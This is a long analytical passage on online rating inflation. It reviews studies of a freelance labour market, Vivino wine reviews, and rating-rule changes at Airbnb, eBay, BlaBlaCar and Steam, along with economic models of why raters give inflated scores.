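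The estimate of this share has varied between drafts. It was at least 35–45% in the 2017 draft. The introduction to the 2020 draft gives more than 50%, although that draft's main estimate is 67.7%. In the abstract of the version published in 2022, Filippas and colleagues give no percentage and write that "much of the observed increase" is inflation. They report that the 2020 results were similar with other training periods and algorithms, but the estimates differ enough between drafts that two thirds is best treated as a rough figure.

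Noise in the comments could also make the estimate too high. The researchers removed very common words before training, and many standard lists of such words include "not". With one of those lists, "would recommend" and "would not recommend" would become the same input. Short comments such as "thanks" also contain little information, so the model predicts a score close to the early average for them. If workers had improved and delighted employers still wrote only "thanks", the prediction would be too low and the method would count some of their satisfaction as inflation.

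### The same sentences in 2008 and 2015

Filippas and colleagues also ran a test that needs no prediction model. They found sentences that appeared word for word in comments from both 2008 and 2015, and compared the average star ratings given with them in each year. They show results for four common sentences of praise, such as "good job" and "would hire again", and four of criticism, such as "unresponsive" and "would not recommend". All eight had higher average ratings in 2015. The largest change they describe is for "terrible", whose average rating rose from 1.4 stars in 2008 to 2.4 in 2015.

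Ratings for sentences of praise rose much less, because they already averaged at least about 4.6 stars in 2008. Since the scale stops at five, the test can't detect most of any further change in how people reward good work. Ratings for criticism had more room to rise, so they show the change in standards more clearly.

Better work could explain part of the increase for "good job", if more of the people who wrote it in 2015 were delighted. It is a less convincing explanation for "terrible", because the employers who wrote that in 2015 would have to be much happier than those who wrote it in 2008. They may have been describing only one part of the job, such as the worker's English, since a sentence can come from a longer comment. But this kind of change is unlikely to have raised the scores for all eight sentences.

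### Wine reviews on Vivino

Janssen and Ribar repeated the text comparison with about 5.45 million English-language reviews on the wine site Vivino, which allows half stars. The average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, but the average rating predicted from the text rose only from 3.76 to 3.77.

They also measured how positive the reviews were, using a program that scores individual words and adjusts for phrases such as "not good". The average stayed roughly constant. The program does not learn from Vivino's stars, so a mistake in the prediction model could not have produced the same result. The program may miss some of what wine drinkers mean, though, since whether "dry" is praise or criticism depends on the wine.

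Unlike Filippas and colleagues, Janssen and Ribar trained their model on reviews from all years, so it learned an average of the standards used over the whole period. Its predictions were too high for the early years, when reviewers were stricter than that average, and too low for the last years. The evidence of inflation is the change over time in the gap between actual and predicted ratings.

Janssen and Ribar propose using the model's RMSE to detect inflation, but RMSE does not show whether predictions are too high or too low. For reviewers they class as experts, the average prediction was 0.15 stars too high in January 2014 and 0.03 too low in December 2020. The stars had therefore risen by 0.18 relative to the text, but someone who looked only at the size of these errors would conclude that text and stars had come closer together.

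The study also tested whether experts resist inflation, and its summaries of the result conflict. In the abstract of the working paper, *In Vi(vi)no Veritas?*, Janßen and Ribar (2023) write that the gap seems stronger for less experienced users, whereas in the introduction the rise is larger for experts (0.20 stars) than for others (0.15). The published introduction keeps that comparison, but the published abstract describes the two groups as consistent.

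Part of the confusion comes from the definition of an expert. The figures in the introduction are for reviewers whose posts attract many comments, whereas the main results define experts as people with about five or more followers. Those results show the same change in the gap for both groups:

| | January 2014 | December 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: average rating | 3.60 | 3.82 | +0.22 |
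| Non-experts: average rating | 3.63 | 3.88 | +0.25 |
| Experts: actual minus predicted | −0.15 | +0.03 | +0.18 |
| Non-experts: actual minus predicted | −0.09 | +0.09 | +0.18 |

By this measure, experts were as prone to inflation as anyone else. But five followers is a low threshold for expertise, so the result may not apply to professional critics.

A more serious limitation is that the data contain at most the 100 most recent reviews of each wine. A popular wine with 50 new reviews a week has only its last two weeks of reviews in the data, while one with ten reviews a year can have reviews going back to 2014. The early part of the data therefore consists mainly of rarely reviewed wines, and the later part includes the popular ones. Janssen and Ribar cite earlier research in which more popular wines on Vivino tended to score higher, so some of the rise in the average may come from this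 change in the mix of wines.

The text comparison corrects for this if people enjoy the popular wines more and their reviews show it, but not if they give a famous label an extra half star and describe it in the same words as any other wine. Researchers could check by following individual wines over the whole period, but this dataset leaves out the older reviews of popular wines.

The data also don't show whether individual drinkers changed. Non-experts contributed only about three reviews each on average, so the reviewers in 2020 were probably mostly different people from those in 2014. Newer users may give more stars than earlier users did to a wine they would call a "nice red".

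If the inflation on Vivino is real, pressure from the person being rated can't be the main cause, since drinkers are rating a wine rather than a person. Drinkers may be copying one another. Janssen and Ribar found that the next rating of a wine matched an expert's rating 40.8% of the time and a non-expert's 35.5% of the time. Those figures don't prove copying, since two people may agree because they drank the same wine.

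### When the language of reviews changes too

Every comparison of ratings with text assumes that people keep using words in the same way. If employers start writing "great" for work they would once have called "good", a model trained on old comments will predict too many stars for new ones, and part of the rating inflation will look like greater satisfaction.

In the labour market, written comments became more positive during the nine months when private scores were falling. If the private scores are a fair guide to satisfaction, the comments had started to inflate as well, though more slowly than the stars had over the long run. Filippas and colleagues quote one employer who called a worker's code the most impressive "in the history of software development". On Vivino, by contrast, the tone of reviews stayed about the same. Perhaps drinkers feel less need to praise a wine than employers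 do to praise a worker they have been talking to for weeks.

Filippas and colleagues argue that inflated language makes their estimate a lower bound, because it can only hide inflation. That would be true if comments revealed satisfaction perfectly. With noisy comments there is also an error in the other direction, and either could be larger. These calculations use their figures, an actual rise of 0.90 stars and a predicted rise of 0.29:

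| Assumption about the comments | Rise due to satisfaction | Rise due to inflation | Inflation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They reflect all real improvement, and language is stable | 0.29 | 0.61 | 68% |
| They reflect half of real improvement, and language is stable | 0.58 | 0.32 | 36% |
| They became more positive only because language inflated | 0 | 0.90 | 100% |

Only the first row matches the assumptions behind the published method. The second and third rows illustrate other assumptions, neither of which is absurd. The long-run share of inflation on this marketplace could therefore be well below or well above two thirds. The claim that some inflation occurred is better supported, because the evidence from private scores doesn't depend on the wording of comments.

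Noise matters less on Vivino because the overall prediction barely moved. If the text reflected only a third of any real improvement, the 0.01-star rise in the prediction would correspond to a real improvement of 0.03 stars, still much less than the 0.19-star rise in ratings. The monthly figures by group make this less certain because they imply that predictions rose by about 0.04 stars for experts and 0.07 for non-experts, though comparing two single months is less reliable than comparing whole years.

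New expressions cause a different problem, which depends on the training period. A model trained only on early comments may give no weight to praise that became fashionable later and so predict too few stars, which would exaggerate inflation. A model trained on all years learns the new words, but from late reviews with inflated scores, so its predictions rise along with the stars and the estimate misses some of the inflation. Researchers could use both approaches on the same reviews and measure how much the estimates differ.

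Researchers could also show old and new comments, without dates, to the same readers and ask how satisfied each writer seems. This would remove the influence of the original stars, but not of changes in language. A present-day reader might find an employer's "good job" from 2008 lukewarm, although it was warm praise at the time. To correct for this, researchers would need an outside measure from both periods, such as whether the employer hired the worker again.

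### What a second measure adds when most scores are perfect

The 2017 draft reports that public scores on the labour market became less informative about workers' quality as the scores approached the maximum of 5. If employers' standards fell further, the scores might not change, because a worker who already had 5 can't be rated higher.

Employers' private answers varied even when they gave workers nearly perfect public scores. We can calculate from the rehiring figures that, among employers who gave more than 4.75 stars, about 78% would definitely hire the worker again and 17% probably would, but nearly 5% probably or definitely would not. A platform that relied on the stars alone would treat all these contracts as equally successful.

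Written comments also have more room to vary. At the beginning of 2016, the average score predicted from the text was 0.75 stars below the maximum, while the actual average was 0.14 stars below it. This doesn't show that the comments are informative, because random comments would also produce varied predictions. To show that the text adds information to the score, researchers would have to test whether comments about workers with perfect scores predict a later outcome, such as the next employer's private opinion.

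The Vivino results are less direct evidence, because ratings there average below 4, well below the ceiling. They do suggest that the amount of text matters. The table in Janssen and Ribar's working paper shows smaller prediction errors for longer reviews, although they conclude that longer reviews are no more informative. For experts, the RMSE was 0.50 stars for long reviews and 0.59 for short ones. For non-experts, it was 0.60 for long reviews and 0.65 for short ones.

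They also interpret the smaller errors for experts as a sign that experts' reviews contain more information. Experts do use more specific words, such as "acid" and "tannin", where others prefer "smooth", which could refer to several qualities. But RMSE also depends on how much the ratings vary. If experts' ratings cluster more tightly around 3.7, a model that ignored the text and always predicted 3.7 would also have a smaller error for them. The same problem affects the comparison between long and short reviews. A fair comparison would measure how much using the text improves on predicting each group's average rating.

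## A model of why raters stop giving bad scores

Employers' reluctance to hurt workers can explain why public scores on the labour market were high, but not by itself why they kept rising. In their 2017 draft, Filippas and colleagues explained the rise with a mathematical model. Its two main assumptions are that future employers judge a score by comparing it with other workers' scores, and that giving a bad score makes the rater worse off.

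### One employer's decision

In the 2020 draft of the model, workers are either good or bad, and each job either succeeds or fails. An employer hires a worker at random, sees the result and leaves a good or a bad score. The next employer sees only this latest score and pays the worker the average output of workers with that score, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

After a success, employers always give a good score. After a failure, they can tell the truth or lie. Telling the truth brings a benefit b, such as the satisfaction of being honest or a reputation for accurate reviews. But a bad score also cuts the worker's next wage by an amount Δ, the penalty, and the employer feels a share c of that loss. This reflected cost includes guilt and complaints. It also includes the risk that other workers will avoid a strict employer, since workers on this marketplace can look up the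 scores an employer has given. The employer lies if

b ≤ c · Δ.

Suppose b is 0.18 and the penalty is 0.36. An employer with c = 0.4 weighs the penalty at 0.144, which is less than b, and tells the truth, while one with c = 0.6 weighs it at 0.216, which is more than b, and lies.

The penalty for a bad score depends on how truthfully other employers rate. Suppose half of all workers are good, and good workers succeed in 80% of jobs and bad workers in 20%. If every employer rates truthfully, 80% of workers with a good score are good, so the wage after a good score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Only 20% of workers with a bad score are good, so their wage is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The penalty is the difference, 0.36.

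If no employer is truthful, every worker has a good score. A good score then carries no information, so the wage after one is the average for all workers, 0.5. A bad score would still prove that a job had failed, so the wage after one would still be 0.32. The penalty for a bad score is therefore only 0.18.

In general, let p be the share of employers who would report a failure truthfully, θ the share of workers who are good, q_H and q_L the success rates of good and bad workers, and k the share of jobs that fail. Then

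Δ(p) = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − pk²),

which is 0.36 / (2 − p) with the numbers above.

### How many employers tell the truth

An employer tells the truth if c is below b/Δ. If F(x) is the share of employers whose c is below x, the market settles where

p = F(b / Δ(p)).

A higher p raises the penalty, which lowers the right-hand side, so only one value of p can satisfy the equation. If c is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and b is 0.18, the equation becomes p = (2 − p)/2, which gives p = 2/3. Half of all jobs succeed, but two thirds of scores are good because a third of employers hide failures.

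With this spread of c, nobody would lie if b were 0.36 or more, and everybody would lie if b were zero. Filippas and colleagues think that if employers care only about themselves, everybody will probably lie, because such employers gain little from honesty. They also give an example with the same worker qualities but a bell-shaped spread of c. Solving their equation shows that about 80% of employers are truthful when the average c is 2.5 times b, about a third when it is 5 times b, and almost none when it is 7.5 times b.

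### When lying makes a bad score costlier

In the basic model of Filippas and colleagues, lying limits itself. Lying makes a good score less impressive but leaves the meaning of a bad one unchanged, so the penalty for a bad score shrinks from 0.36 towards 0.18. Each employer who lies therefore gives the others less reason to lie. The paper's introduction describes the opposite, a vicious circle in which the same two stars do more harm to a worker as scores rise, so employers become even less willing to give them.

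An appendix to the draft adds disasters to the model. These cost the employer 1, happen only with bad workers, and always get a bad score. As employers stop reporting ordinary failures, a growing share of the remaining bad scores are for disasters. A bad score therefore becomes stronger evidence of a bad worker, which lowers the wage a worker gets after receiving one.

That isn't quite enough for a vicious circle, because the wage after a good score can fall too, and the penalty is the gap between them. These are the penalties in three cases, all with equal numbers of good and bad workers:

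| | All employers report ordinary failures | Half do | None do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disasters | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Disasters in 10% of bad workers' jobs | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary failures equally common for good and bad workers | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The middle row keeps the success rates at 80% and 20%. As more employers lie, the penalty falls at first and rises only once most of them already lie.

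In the last row, good workers succeed in 80% of jobs and bad workers in 60%. Both have ordinary failures in 20% of jobs, and bad workers have disasters in the other 20%. Since ordinary failures are equally common for both, they are no evidence of a worker's quality. A bad score is only weak evidence that the worker is bad if employers report every failure, but it is proof if they report only disasters. Reporting only disasters therefore lowers the wage after a bad score from 0.53 to 0.40, while the wage after a good score hardly changes.

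The vicious circle is therefore possible if ordinary failures reveal little about a worker and employers still report the disasters. In that case a market can also have two stable outcomes, so two marketplaces with identical rules could end up at opposite extremes. Suppose every employer has the same c, and b is 0.15c. If all employers are honest, one who gives a bad score loses 0.10c, which is less than b, so they stay honest. If they all hide ordinary failures, one who gives a bad score loses 0.22c, which is more than b, so they keep hiding them.

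### Fast at first, then flat

Filippas and colleagues predict that scores rise quickly at first and then level off. They assume that everyone starts out honest and that only employers whose latest job failed reconsider whether to rate truthfully. In the example with p = 2/3, the truthful share falls from 100% to 75%, 69% and 67% in successive rounds, and the share of good scores rises from 50% to 62%, 66% and 66%. Their proof assumes, unlike their main formula, that the penalty grows as lying spreads, but the main formula gives the same pattern in this example.

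The result depends on employers adjusting gradually. If all of them reconsidered every round, the truthful share would fall from 100% to 50%, rebound to 75% and keep swinging around 67%.

Scores on the labour market followed this pattern, with almost half of the rise coming in 2007. This only weakly supports the model, because any average approaching five stars has to level off. The model also measures time in rounds of hiring, so it doesn't predict how many months or years the rise should take.

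A new rating question is a better test of the model because its scores have had no time to inflate. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) describes a test of new questions on an online labour market. Average scores did not visibly inflate in 90 days, when the model predicts the fastest rise. This result counts against the model only if low scores on the new questions could harm workers. Many clients may also have hired too rarely in that time to change their habits. Scores from clients who gave many ratings did inflate, but slowly, by perhaps one point after 100 ratings.

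That slow rise suggests that people learn to inflate with experience of a site. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?* similarly describes reviewers going through newcomer, inflator and veteran phases as they become part of a community. Newcomers are less likely to inflate. In the reflected-cost model, by contrast, everyone knows from the start how many others lie, so newcomers have no reason to rate differently.

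If raters learn to inflate their scores, a site's average also depends on how fast the site is growing. A steady supply of new raters should keep scores down for a long time, as *Designing Informative Rating Systems* points out. When growth slows, experienced raters make up a larger share, so the average rises even if each new group of raters behaves like the last.

### Ratings of people and ratings of products

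The reflected-cost model predicts the most inflation where people rate other people, as on Uber or Airbnb. Workers and hosts often have few ratings and are easy to replace, so each score matters more to them, and the rater has usually dealt with them in person. Filippas and colleagues expect much less inflation for films and other products, where the rater probably feels no reflected cost. They also expect little inflation on Yelp, where reviewers may take pride in honesty, which raises b.

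Wine is a difficult case for this prediction because ratings on Vivino rose by 0.19 stars even though a bottle can't object to a bad score. Many members use the site just to keep tasting notes, according to Janssen and Ribar, which makes a reflected cost even less likely.

*When Sheep Shop* (2018) found that average beer ratings on BeerAdvocate and RateBeer also rose from year to year between 2001 and August 2017, while their spread shrank. The paper suggests score inflation as one interpretation, assuming that the beers stayed about equally good. Without a second measure of satisfaction, we can't rule out that drinkers were enjoying better beer.

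The sizes of these increases are weak evidence of whether ratings inflate more when people rate one another. As the model would predict, scores rose much less on Vivino than on the labour market, where they rose by more than a star. But people also rated one another on the four other marketplaces that Filippas and colleagues examined, and scores there rose by only a few tenths of a star at most. Those scores were already close to five, so they had less room to rise than wine ratings did.

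Part of the model could still apply to wine. If most decent wines get 4 stars, a drinker who gives a decent wine 3 stars will seem to be warning people off it, so she may give it 4 as well. This would help keep a generous norm in place once it existed, but it doesn't explain what pushed ratings up.

### Rewards attached to a high score

Sellers can also inflate their own scores by buying fake reviews. Nguyen (2026), in *Suspicious Perfection*, models sellers who each have an honest rating and can pay to display a higher one. A higher score can bring more sales because buyers trust it. The score itself can also earn a separate reward, such as a badge or a better place in search results. Buyers know that some sellers cheat but can't tell which ones.

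In Nguyen's main example, half of all sellers are good, and displayed ratings run from 4.4 to 5.0. Without cheating, 83% of sellers with 5.0 would be good, and 81% of those with 4.9. To display 5.0, a seller with an honest 4.9 needs one fake review for every real one, while a seller with an honest 4.4 needs eleven. The table shows what happens when the platform adds a bonus for displaying 5.0, measured in the same units as the seller's profit:

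| Bonus | Sellers displaying 5.0 | Good sellers among those with 5.0 | Good sellers among those with 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 79% | 68% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 16 | 93% | 53% | 81% |
| 40 | 99.5% | 50% | 81% |

With a bonus of 2, a nearly perfect score is better evidence of quality than a perfect one, because sellers who are willing to cheat mostly aim for 5.0 and most sellers with a 4.9 earned it. With a bonus of 40, an honest 4.9 is still a good sign, but buyers almost never see one, and the rating system is worth more than 98% less to them than with no bonus.

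Nguyen proves that this reversal requires the separate reward. If 5.0 brought neither a larger reward nor more trust than 4.9, no seller would pay extra to reach it. Only honest sellers would then display 5.0, making it the more trustworthy score. The proof assumes that good and bad sellers with the same honest rating find cheating equally easy.

The model doesn't include time, so it can explain a gradual rise in scores only if the rewards grew or cheating became cheaper. Fake reviews are also an unlikely cause of the rise on the labour market, because employers could rate a worker only after a contract, and larger contracts counted for more in the worker's average.

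### Platforms that gain from lenient ratings

A platform that earns commission on every sale may have little reason to expose bad sellers. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models a platform that labels each seller good or bad and chooses how accurate the labels are. Good sellers deliver, and bad ones keep the money without delivering. Buyers see the label before deciding whether to buy, and sellers gradually copy whichever behaviour earns more.

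In one of their examples, an honest sale is worth 0.85 to the seller and the same to the buyer. A dishonest one earns the seller 1 and costs the buyer 1. The platform takes 0.72 from the seller each time, which leaves good sellers with 0.13 per sale and bad sellers with 0.28. Good sellers can survive only if their label brings them enough extra customers. If g is the share of good sellers labelled good and f is the share of bad sellers labelled good, this requires

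g × 0.13 > f × 0.28.

So f must stay below 46% even if the platform recognises every good seller (g = 1). Above that limit, good sellers disappear, buyers stop buying and the platform earns nothing.

Below the limit, a platform that sometimes mislabels good sellers earns more by being lenient towards bad ones, though the gain can be small. If g is 90%, the model's equations imply that raising f from 10% to 30% increases the share of visits that end in a sale from 91.5% to 91.8%. When accurate labels are expensive to produce, the platform may even profit by paying to make bad sellers harder to recognise.

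A platform that sets its own commission has more reason to be accurate. Raising the commission to 0.80 would leave good sellers with 0.05 per sale and bad ones with 0.20, lowering the limit on f from 46% to 25%. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin find that platforms free to choose their commission tend to set a high one and invest in better labels.

This model has no raters, because the platform assigns the labels directly. Real platforms influence scores less directly, for example by tolerating fake reviews or choosing which evaluations to show. Like Nguyen's model, this one explains why scores might be too high but not why they would rise year after year, unless the platform's costs or policies change.

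### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

All these models predict that high scores become less informative. Filippas and colleagues found that differences between workers explained less and less of the variation in scores on the labour market, with the unexplained share growing from 32% to 70% between 2007 and 2016. That fits reflected costs, but it would fit cheating sellers or a lenient platform equally well. Other observations separate the explanations better:

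| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Reflected cost | The same raters give higher scores once a low score can harm the person they rate |
| Learned habit | A rater's scores rise with the number of ratings given, whatever the year |
| Reward for a displayed score | Sellers bunch at the score that earns a new badge, with no improvement in quality |
| Lenient platform | Displayed scores rise more than the scores that customers submit |
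| Better value for money | Private scores and repeat purchases rise along with public scores |

On the labour market, public scores rose while the same employers' private scores for the same contracts fell. Reflected costs explain this more easily than the other causes, because cheaper or better work should have raised both scores, and a lenient platform would not change what employers think in private. Another test is to compare how candidly the same employer rates workers with many ratings and workers with few. One bad score does little harm to a worker with 200 ratings, so if reflected costs matter, the employer should be more candid about that worker than about one with only two.

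The Vivino reviews also help narrow down the causes. Fake five-star reviews usually praise the product, so a wave of them should have made the text more positive, but the text did not become more positive. A change in Vivino's policy is harder to rule out. The site sells wine and may benefit from high ratings, and a new rating screen could raise the stars without changing what people write.

Researchers also need to check whether prices changed. *The Effect of Price on Firm Reputation* used daily menu prices and ratings from a large restaurant platform and found that a 1% price increase lowered the average rating by 3–5%. At an average of 4 stars, that is 0.12 to 0.20 stars, as large as the whole rise on Vivino. If prices fall while a platform grows, its ratings can rise because customers get a better deal.

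Nguyen recommends testing a reward's effect by comparing ratings before and after the platform changes the reward, using a measure of quality that does not depend on the stars, such as independent audits or complaint outcomes. Bunching of ratings just above the threshold for a badge would not be enough evidence alone, because a seller just below the threshold can also reach it by giving better service.

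One could test reflected costs directly by making low scores more harmful to workers while keeping each rater anonymous. Workers could not then retaliate against a particular employer, so if scores rose but satisfaction did not, that would suggest employers were concerned for the workers. The labour market came close to running this test in March 2015, when it announced that it would publish averages of the private scores.

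## What happened when platforms changed their rating rules

### Publishing scores that had been private

In March 2015, after collecting private scores for ten months, the labour market began showing their average on each worker's profile. It updated the average only after five new scores had come in. If a worker's first five employers gave 10, 10, 10, 10 and 4, the profile would show 8.8, and the worker would know that somebody was unhappy but not who.

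A low private score could now hurt a worker's chances of being hired, so the reflected-cost model predicts that private scores would start to inflate. They could also have risen because the new averages helped employers choose better workers. To distinguish between these explanations, Filippas and colleagues again used written comments as a second measure, this time with a model trained before the release to predict private scores.

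Actual and predicted scores were close before the release. Afterwards the actual scores rose and the predicted ones did not, which widened the gap by an average of 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, or about 8% of its standard deviation across contracts. The gap widened by 0.14 points among scores from the same employers, so an influx of generous employers can't explain it. The researchers' preferred estimate is an immediate rise of 0.07 points plus 0.011 points each month, or about 0.2 points after a year.

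This effect is small. On a five-star scale, 0.13 points would be roughly 0.06 stars, whereas the public scores rose by 0.53 stars in 2007 alone. Private scores already averaged more than 9 out of 10, so they had less room to rise. The release also applied to everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, and another change in spring 2015 that affected scores but not comments would have produced the same pattern. The continued rise fits the reflected-cost model, in which employers adjust gradually.

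Guilt is a more likely cause than fear of retaliation, because workers couldn't trace a low score to a particular employer. Another explanation, from Filippas and colleagues, is that workers may have started telling employers that the private score now counted. Employers might then have felt pressured to give a high score, or learned how much harm a low one could do. That pressure could influence even an employer who felt no guilt.

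On the labour market, private feedback lost some of its resistance to inflation once it could affect a worker's next job. This limits a common recommendation, made by Holtz and Fradkin (2020) in *Tit for Tat?*, that platforms rely more on private feedback because it inflates less.

### Taking away the chance to retaliate

Airbnb tested the fear of retaliation more directly. Guests and hosts rate each other, and each side used to be able to read the other's review before writing its own. In May and June 2014, Airbnb randomly assigned hosts either to this arrangement or to one that hid both reviews until both sides had posted or a time limit had passed. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) compares the two arrangements.

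Hiding the reviews made guests slightly more critical. The share of five-star ratings fell from 74% to 73%, and the share of reviews with negative wording rose from 13% to 14%. Holtz and Fradkin estimate that the average rating fell by 0.25%, or about 0.01 stars. They also report that guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, presumably because some had been revenge for a bad review. When Airbnb extended the rule to the whole site that July, five-star ratings became less common and three- and four-star ratings more common.

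Fear of retaliation therefore explains very little of why Airbnb's ratings are so high. The labour market's scores support this conclusion, since they rose even though the platform had always revealed both sides' feedback simultaneously. But hiding reviews can't remove a guest's reluctance to hurt a friendly host, and an experiment of about a month can't show whether hiding them slows inflation over several years.

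Who leaves a review seems to matter more. Another Airbnb experiment offered a $25 coupon for a review to a random selection of guests who had gone many days without leaving one. Holtz and Fradkin report that the coupon raised the review rate by 70% and lowered the share of five-star ratings by eight percentage points. The extra reviewers therefore made up 41% (0.7/1.7) of those who reviewed when offered the coupon. If the coupon didn't change the scores of people who would have reviewed anyway, the extra reviewers gave five stars about 19 percentage points less often than the others (8/0.41). The experiment covered only guests who were slow to review, so this figure doesn't apply to every guest who stays silent.

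Although reviews became more candid, Fradkin and colleagues found no reduction in adverse selection, the problem of poor sellers surviving because buyers can't tell them from good ones.

On eBay, a similar reform seems to have improved sellers' behaviour instead. In May 2008 the company stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers, so buyers could complain without risking a bad mark in return. To measure this effect, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) used a separate set of detailed seller ratings that eBay left unchanged. eBay displayed these only as moving averages, so sellers could not trace them to individual buyers even before the reform.

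*Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in Anonymous Markets*, an earlier version of the study, reports that poorly rated sellers did not leave the site in greater numbers. The detailed ratings of all sellers who stayed improved significantly, especially for those who had been rated poorly. Klein and colleagues think ratings rose mainly because sellers tried harder once buyers could criticise them freely.

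A rise in scores after a reform can therefore reflect better service. Sellers already couldn't trace the detailed ratings, so the reform gave buyers no obvious new reason to be generous in them. However, some buyers may have used the detailed ratings for complaints they were afraid to make openly, and no longer needed to after 2008. In that case the detailed ratings would have risen without any improvement in service.

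### New labels on a ride platform

Koren could only guess that new labels had lifted Netflix ratings in 2004. BlaBlaCar, a French site where drivers sell spare seats on long journeys, is a better-documented case. Lambin and Palikot (2026), in *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, describe three rating systems the site has used. Until February 2014 it asked passengers only whether they would travel with the person again. It then switched to five stars and labelled the top two ratings "Extraordinaire" and "Excellent". In 2016 it kept the five stars but renamed those labels "Parfait" (perfect) and "Très bien" (very good).

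Average ratings were fairly stable under each system but changed sharply when the system changed. Lambin and Palikot used a language model to estimate from each review's text how many stars the passenger would give. The average estimate rose only slightly and gradually over the years, so a sudden change in ride quality probably didn't cause the jumps in ratings.

The 2016 change is the most useful comparison because the number of stars stayed the same. Ratings rose, probably because passengers would call a journey with a punctual driver and a comfortable car "perfect" but hardly "extraordinary". There was no similar shift on MovieLens when it removed its explanation of the stars, perhaps because regular users already knew what they meant by four stars.

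Lambin and Palikot also tested how much a single rating revealed about a driver. They took ratings that drivers received after their first 20 reviews and used each one to predict the average tone of the driver's next ten reviews:

| Rating system | In use | Variation in later reviews explained by one rating |
|---|---|---|
| Would you travel again? | Until February 2014 | 0.5% |
| Five stars, "Extraordinaire" at the top | August 2014 to January 2016 | 2.1% |
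| Five stars, "Parfait" at the top | From March 2016 | 3.7% |

The percentages are low partly because both a single rating and the tone of a review are noisy. Comparing the systems is more informative. Under the older star labels, drivers who received five stars later got reviews only 0.016 points warmer, on the five-point text measure, than drivers who received four. Under the new labels, the difference was 0.035 points. The top two ratings made up about 93% of all ratings under the older labels, so distinguishing them more clearly could add a lot of information.

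BlaBlaCar did not assign the rating systems at random, and the drivers may also have changed. If drivers varied more in quality after 2016, a rating would explain more of the variation in later reviews even with the old labels. Lambin and Palikot were cautious about mixing ratings from different systems, and their main analysis used only those from the latest one.

Garg and Johari's experiment on an online labour market avoided this problem by assigning rating scales at random. Verbal scales with mostly positive answers spread the ratings out and made them more informative about workers' quality. These labels made the top answer harder to choose, whereas BlaBlaCar's made it easier. Both changes could help, because labels are useful when people who had different experiences choose different answers. If nearly everyone is choosing between two answers that mean almost the same thing, their choice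 depends more on how they interpret the words than on how the ride went.

### A prompt that quadrupled the reviews

The PC game store Steam changed who it asked for ratings but kept the rating format the same. Players either recommend a game or don't, and the game's score is the percentage of positive reviews. On 30 October 2019, Steam began prompting people to review games they had recently played, and reviews rose from about 17,000 to 70,000 a day. In *Ask More, Hear Less*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the prompts to study whether a score that changes less also contains less information.

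Steam doesn't publish when its review prompt appears, but Chen and colleagues inferred that it appears after three hours of play. Once the prompt launched, players wrote 4.25 times as many reviews in the half hour after reaching three hours as in the half hour before. There was no such jump before the launch. The researchers therefore compared reviews on either side of three hours, before and after the launch, in a dataset of 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. They estimate that 96% of the extra reviews were positive, compared with 86% of reviews written just before three hours.

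To see whether scores still responded to changes in opinion, they used reviews from people with less than two hours of play, whom this prompt does not reach. The table shows how closely the other two groups followed these early reviews:

| | 2–3 hours: before | 2–3 hours: after | 3–4 hours: before | 3–4 hours: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score per one-point change in early reviews | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
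| The same, using the ratio of praise to complaints | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Correlation with early reviews, 20 reviews per group | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Correlation with early reviews, all reviews | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

In the first row, when the early score fell by 10 points, the score among people with 3–4 hours of play fell by 7.3 points before the launch and by only 1.8 points after it.

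Part of the reason is arithmetic. A game with 80% positive reviews has four positive reviews for every negative one. If that ratio halves to two to one, the score falls by 13 points, to 67%. A game with 95% positive reviews has a ratio of 19 to one, and halving it lowers the score by only 4.5 points. In general, if R is the positive share and x is the logarithm of the ratio of praise to complaints, a small change in x changes the score by

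dR = R(1 − R) · dx,

and R(1 − R) shrinks as R approaches 1. This is compression without any loss of information, because someone who knows the formula can work back from the small fall to the change in opinion.

The second row of the table measures changes in the ratio itself, which removes this effect. The response still weakened above the threshold, from 0.85 to 0.57, so arithmetic doesn't fully explain the drop. Chen and colleagues estimate that the extra reviews responded about half as strongly as voluntary ones. This makes sense if players who hate an update stop playing before the prompt reaches them. The estimate is less certain than the one in percentage points, because the difference was statistically clear in only 13 of their 24 checks.

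Each extra review therefore said less about recent changes, but there were many more of them. If n is the number of reviews and φ is the share of the response that remains, the prompt multiplies the ratio of signal to noise by

φ · √(n′R′(1 − R′) / (nR(1 − R))),

where the primes mark values after the launch. Suppose φ is 0.7 and R(1 − R) falls to 55% of its old value, which is close to what happened on Steam. With the same number of reviews, the ratio falls to 0.7 × √0.55, or 0.52 of what it was. With four times as many, it is 0.7 × √2.2, or 1.04, so the extra reviews make up for the loss.

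The last two rows of the table fit this calculation fairly well. With 20 reviews per group, the correlation fell by 0.09 more above the threshold than below it. With all the reviews, it fell by only 0.03 more, which could be chance. But given the uncertainty in that estimate, the extra fall could be as large as 0.13, about a third of the original correlation.

### Labels that stopped reacting

Steam also gives each score a label, such as "Very Positive", based on fixed percentage cutoffs. The researchers applied the same cutoffs to their two groups in months when the early score dropped by at least 10 points. Among people with 3–4 hours of play, the label fell in 42% of these months before the launch and 12% after. Among those with 2–3 hours, it fell in 47% before and 41% after. A label with fixed cutoffs can therefore stop responding to changes even when the reviews behind it still contain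 most of the information about them.

Chen and colleagues recommend setting new thresholds after a change like this, but new thresholds don't fully restore the detection of downturns. They reconstructed the public score from all playtimes and tested simple warning rules on it. With false alarms allowed in 10% of calm months, a rule based on a fall in the score detected 38% of downturns before the launch and 27% after. At 20%, detection fell from 56% to 39%. The prompt may not have caused the whole decline, because early reviews also became a less reliable guide and the public score has no unprompted group for comparison.

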